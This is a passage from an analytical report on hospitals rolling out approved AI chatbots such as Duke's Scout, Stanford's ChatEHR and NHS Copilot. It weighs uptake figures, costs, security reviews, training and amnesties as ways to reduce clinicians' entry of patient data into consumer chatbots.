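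ChatGPT for Clinicians offers better privacy terms than an ordinary personal account, including an optional business associate agreement (BAA). According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*, it does not connect to medical record systems, so a doctor still has to paste in text from the record. The BAA covers one clinician's workspace, and OpenAI directs organisations that want central controls to its enterprise product. Registered nurses are not on the list of eligible professions. A hospital could approve these accounts, but it would depend on each clinician to sign the agreement and stay in the right workspace.

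### What the deployments measured

Boston Children's offered InternalGPT to about 15,800 employees, of whom 2,149 requested access in the first 14 months. A third of them never logged in. Only 1,134 people, about 7% of the workforce, used it at least once.

Stanford began with a separate chatbot called SecureGPT, launched in January 2024, which gave staff a choice of models and allowed patient data. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that having to copy and paste from the chart limited its adoption, particularly for summaries of long records. Stanford therefore built ChatEHR into the record and opened it to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. Within three months, 1,075 people had completed the training and held 23,000 sessions. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

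Scout spread faster. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* reports that Duke made it available to 8,306 accounts on 9 July 2026, and that 1,768 people used it for the first time in the next 29 days. Before that, it had gained an average of about three new users a day.

The largest rollout is in the English NHS. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announces access to Microsoft 365 Copilot for 505,000 staff, expected by October 2026, after a trial with more than 30,000 people in 90 organisations. The trial found an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day. Digital Watch's *Microsoft AI trial boosts NHS productivity and frees frontline time* reports that staff across the NHS without one of these licences can use a simpler version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost.

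| Deployment | People offered access | Uptake | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternalGPT, Boston Children's, December 2023 to January 2025 | About 15,800 | 1,134 users | Administration was the most common reason for signing up |
| AI platform, Magdeburg, from March 2025 | 1,484 | 322 registered | Varied by job, from letters to decision support |
| ChatEHR, Stanford, from September 2025 | About 7,000 | Over 3,400 active users by July 2026 | Summaries |
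| ChatGPT Enterprise, Mayo Clinic hospital medicine, January to February 2026 | One division | 35 participants | Documentation and summaries by the end |
| Scout, Duke, system-wide from July 2026 | 8,306 | 1,768 new users in 29 days | Summaries (40% of all tasks since September 2025) |
| Copilot, NHS England, 2026 | 505,000 planned | More than 30,000 in the earlier trial | Letters, minutes and discharge administration expected |

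None of these accounts gives a figure for consumer chatbot use before or after an approved tool became available. Duke and Stanford analysed logs from their own tools, which cannot record what a doctor types elsewhere. None of the ten questions in Magdeburg's questionnaire was about outside tools. The Mayo surveys covered only the pilot, and NHS England's announcement is about time saved. Rader and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture consumer chatbot use, and that many employees may use consumer chatbots alongside or instead of InternalGPT.

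When people who had signed up for InternalGPT but barely used it were asked why, 39% of the 142 who replied chose "other". A common explanation was that they had access to another AI platform or did not need one that complied with HIPAA. Some may have meant a different approved tool and others ChatGPT, so the survey may have reached some unsanctioned users without identifying them.

High uptake of an approved tool is weak evidence that clinicians have switched from consumer chatbots, because the tool also creates new uses. A typical Scout task processed roughly half a million tokens, far more than anyone would copy from a chart by hand. Most of those summaries probably replaced reading the record, or nothing at all, rather than a prompt to a consumer chatbot. Doctors do use ChatGPT for letters like the one in the invented case, but under 1% of Scout tasks asked for a message to a patient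 or another outside reader.

Clinicians may also try an approved tool and then stop using it. Among early Scout users whom Duke could follow for six months, 46% used it in the sixth month. The rest may have lost interest in AI or gone back to another chatbot.

Some indirect evidence points each way. Netskope found that personal accounts became less common as managed ones spread, which is consistent with staff switching, although its figures don't cover personal phones. Among British GPs, however, the share using ChatGPT doubled in the same year that scribes became popular. Nobody recorded which scribes the practices had approved, but GPs who gained one evidently did not give up ChatGPT in large numbers.

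### What would have to be true for staff to switch

An approved tool can reduce disclosures only among people who have access to it, start using it and move their patient data to it. If staff enter patient data at similar rates, the effect is roughly:

reduction = share with access × share of those who adopt it × share of their patient-data prompts that move

Suppose 70% of a hospital's consumer chatbot users get access to an approved tool, half of them adopt it, and those who do move 80% of their prompts containing patient data to it. Disclosures to consumer chatbots would fall by 28%, the product of the three shares. If each share were 90%, they would fall by 73%. The hospital's usage dashboard would look encouraging in either case. This calculation will underestimate the effect if the heaviest users of consumer chatbots are also the most willing to switch, which is quite likely.

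Access to approved chatbots is narrower than the announcements suggest. Duke left registered nurses out of its July expansion, although nurses who had joined earlier averaged 36 tasks each, compared with 28 for attending physicians. Those nurses were probably unusually keen. At Stanford Medicine Children's Health, an approved chatbot has been available mainly to nonclinical staff, according to 24x7. Boston's employees had to explain on a form why they wanted InternalGPT, and it could connect to the model only through the hospital's private network. Magdeburg's users asked for a mobile version. A doctor who does paperwork on a phone at the end of a shift is unlikely to switch to a tool that works only at a desk.

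Whether Scout is faster than a consumer chatbot depends on the task. Scout's median response time was 40 seconds, and one in ten responses took more than two and a half minutes. A consumer chatbot can reword a paragraph in a few seconds. For a question about a long record, Scout is probably quicker because the clinician does not have to copy anything. In a randomised trial at Duke, Scout cut the time clinicians needed for a set of tasks by 38%, but the trial did not test whether they preferred it to ChatGPT.

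Quality seems to matter less to people who have asked for an approved tool than to people who use unapproved ones. InternalGPT received new models several months after their public release and could not search the internet, but only 6% of the inactive users who replied said they needed better answers. About half had not had time to explore it, and 22% could not work out how to use it. Among the clinical staff in Wolters Kluwer's survey who used unauthorised tools, 24% said these worked better than the approved ones. The 6% and 24% figures both come from small groups, and only one in ten of the people Rader and colleagues contacted replied.

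In Magdeburg, 34 of the 91 people who completed the survey criticised the quality of the answers. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* reports that some Mayo clinicians still preferred OpenEvidence for higher-stakes questions because it links to its sources. Hospitals may therefore need to offer a medical reference tool alongside a general chatbot.

The approved tool must also permit patient data. If a hospital forbids patient data in its approved chatbot, staff can use it for literature questions, but they still have no approved tool for writing the summaries and letters that expose patients most.

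Clinicians may not trust even an approved chatbot with patient data. *ChatGPT Use Among Pediatric Health Care Providers* reports that 74% of 367 respondents would use a version of ChatGPT that complied with HIPAA. Most would be comfortable entering a diagnosis, but only 37% would enter whole notes from a chart. At Mayo, some clinicians worried about privacy although they knew that the account complied with HIPAA. The concern came up in 4 of 20 answers early in the pilot and 7 of 17 at the end, but with so few answers, the rise may be due to chance.

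At Boston Children's, where an approved chatbot was available, 14% of employees asked for it, compared with the 74% in the survey. The two groups differ because the hospital's figure includes people in every kind of job, but the gap is large enough to suggest that surveys of intentions overstate how many people would use an approved chatbot.

After its breach, Johns Hopkins Bayview directed staff to its approved AI tools. If the employee who uploaded the spreadsheet already had access to those tools, access alone did not prevent the upload. The employee may also not have known about the tools, or the tools may not have been able to do the job.

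### Rader and Brownstein's argument

Benjamin Rader and John Brownstein, who work on digital health at Boston Children's, had previously argued that hospitals should bring the tools clinicians already use into a secure environment. In their October 2026 commentary on Petersson and colleagues' study, they still hold that view but add that institutional agility is "not a universal remedy", because even well-resourced hospitals cannot keep up with how fast new tools appear.

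Their argument is that hospitals need public trust as well as speed. A clinician thinks about the patient in the room, while a health system has to serve a population for decades, and one well-publicised failure can discredit a technology for years. They combine the two factors in a table of four outcomes:

| | Little investment in trust | Much investment in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Shadow AI persists, unmonitored | Good intentions, but informal workarounds continue |
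| Fast response | Tools arrive quickly and risk a public backlash | Approved tools meet clinical needs, and the pull of shadow AI weakens |

Their example of a backlash is the NHS Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies. NHS England credits the platform with about 110,000 more patients treated in operating theatres and a 15% reduction in discharge delays. Yet about 60,000 patients withdrew their records through the national data opt-out over roughly four months in mid-2026. In July a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop the platform in February 2027, when the contract allows it.

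The example supports the claim that useful technology can lose public support, but it is weak evidence about shadow AI. The people who objected were patients, and a patient's distrust of Palantir does not lead a doctor to open ChatGPT. In the table, workarounds continue in both of the slow boxes, however much the hospital invests in trust. Clinicians would therefore switch mainly because of speed, while trust explains whether patients would accept the result. Both are good but separate reasons for open review.

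Rader and Brownstein offer no data showing that unapproved use falls in hospitals that review tools quickly. Their own hospital's experience is mixed, since they and other researchers reported that InternalGPT had low uptake. Brownstein also has some stake in the approved route, as OpenAI quoted him in the announcement of its healthcare products.

A faster review could also miss security problems like those found at Duke, where security review and governance approval took from January to April 2026. The reviewers found that an early version of Scout relied on the record system to decide which patients a user could see and did no check of its own. They also found that its audit logs needed to be independently verifiable. Duke fixed these problems before the wider launch. Meanwhile, it kept admitting groups of clinicians under a research protocol that required consent and training. This staged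 approach probably meets the need for speed better than a shorter review would.

### Cost, small practices and remaining risks

The cost of the model itself is falling quickly. At Duke, the median Scout task cost $1.35 in February 2026 and $0.27 by early August, partly because Duke stopped letting users search a patient's entire history. The busiest week still cost about $12,000, not counting the people who built and supported the tool. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the NHS deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person. Stanford expects its tools to save $6 million in their first year, although this is the builders' own initial estimate.

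Grünig and colleagues estimate that running the model on the hospital's own machines costs €150 per million tokens, about ten times the price of a public cloud service. They accept the extra expense to keep control of the data. A faster model would halve the cost, but a tool that reads as much of the record as Scout does would still be hard to afford.

Usage limits can keep costs down but make the approved tool less attractive. InternalGPT users had 50,000 to 100,000 tokens a month, far less than a typical Scout task uses. Few people reached the limit, but several said they were "stressed" or "worried" about reaching it. Personal accounts may have limits too, but a clinician who reaches the limit on one chatbot can switch to another.

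Small practices lack Duke's engineers and committees. Physicians Practice (2026) describes a worker who asks a chatbot to soften the tone of a message and sends the result, with no log, review or contract. ChatGPT for Clinicians might suit a doctor who owns the practice and can sign the BAA. It would not cover the receptionist, so the practice would need an enterprise product or a function in its record software. The NHS allocates its Copilot licences through trusts, which run hospitals and community services, so GP practices may not get them.

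Approval can be slow even in a well-funded programme. Duke's users had saved 752 reusable Scout prompts by August 2026, but only two had been approved for use across the health system. Individuals could still use their own saved prompts without waiting for approval if they checked each answer, though this leaves the checking to busy people.

Approved tools also carry risks. The hospital's log of prompts and answers becomes another store of patient data to protect, and the answers can be wrong. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. At Duke, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt found that the model sometimes added up medicine doses incorrectly. The errors looked plausible, and the team changed the prompt before any reached a patient's chart. Consumer chatbots can make the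 same mistakes, but clinicians may check answers less carefully when their hospital has approved the tool.

### Training and amnesty

Training seems to help people start using an approved tool. Duke required a course of about 11 minutes, and 78% of those who completed it by 6 August had used Scout by then, typically within two days. But two-thirds of eligible clinicians had not taken the course, and those who had were presumably the ones who wanted the tool. In Boston, a short demonstration might also have helped the people who could not work out how to use InternalGPT.

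None of these studies tested whether training reduces clinicians' use of consumer chatbots. Stanford's training video covers writing prompts and checking answers. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* sensibly recommends mandatory training for each role, including privacy rules, with a clear list of approved tools and permitted uses, but no evaluation supports this advice.

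An amnesty would let staff report past disclosures with reduced or no punishment. No hospital appears to have published an evaluation of one for chatbot use. An amnesty could help a hospital notify patients and learn which tasks its approved tools don't cover. But each report could start the legal time limit for notification, and HHS's rule on sanctions prevents American hospitals from promising complete immunity.

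A successful amnesty would at first increase the number of reported disclosures, even if staff were entering less patient data than before. A hospital would need to survey staff anonymously before the amnesty and again some months later to tell whether the increase came from better reporting or from staff entering more patient data.
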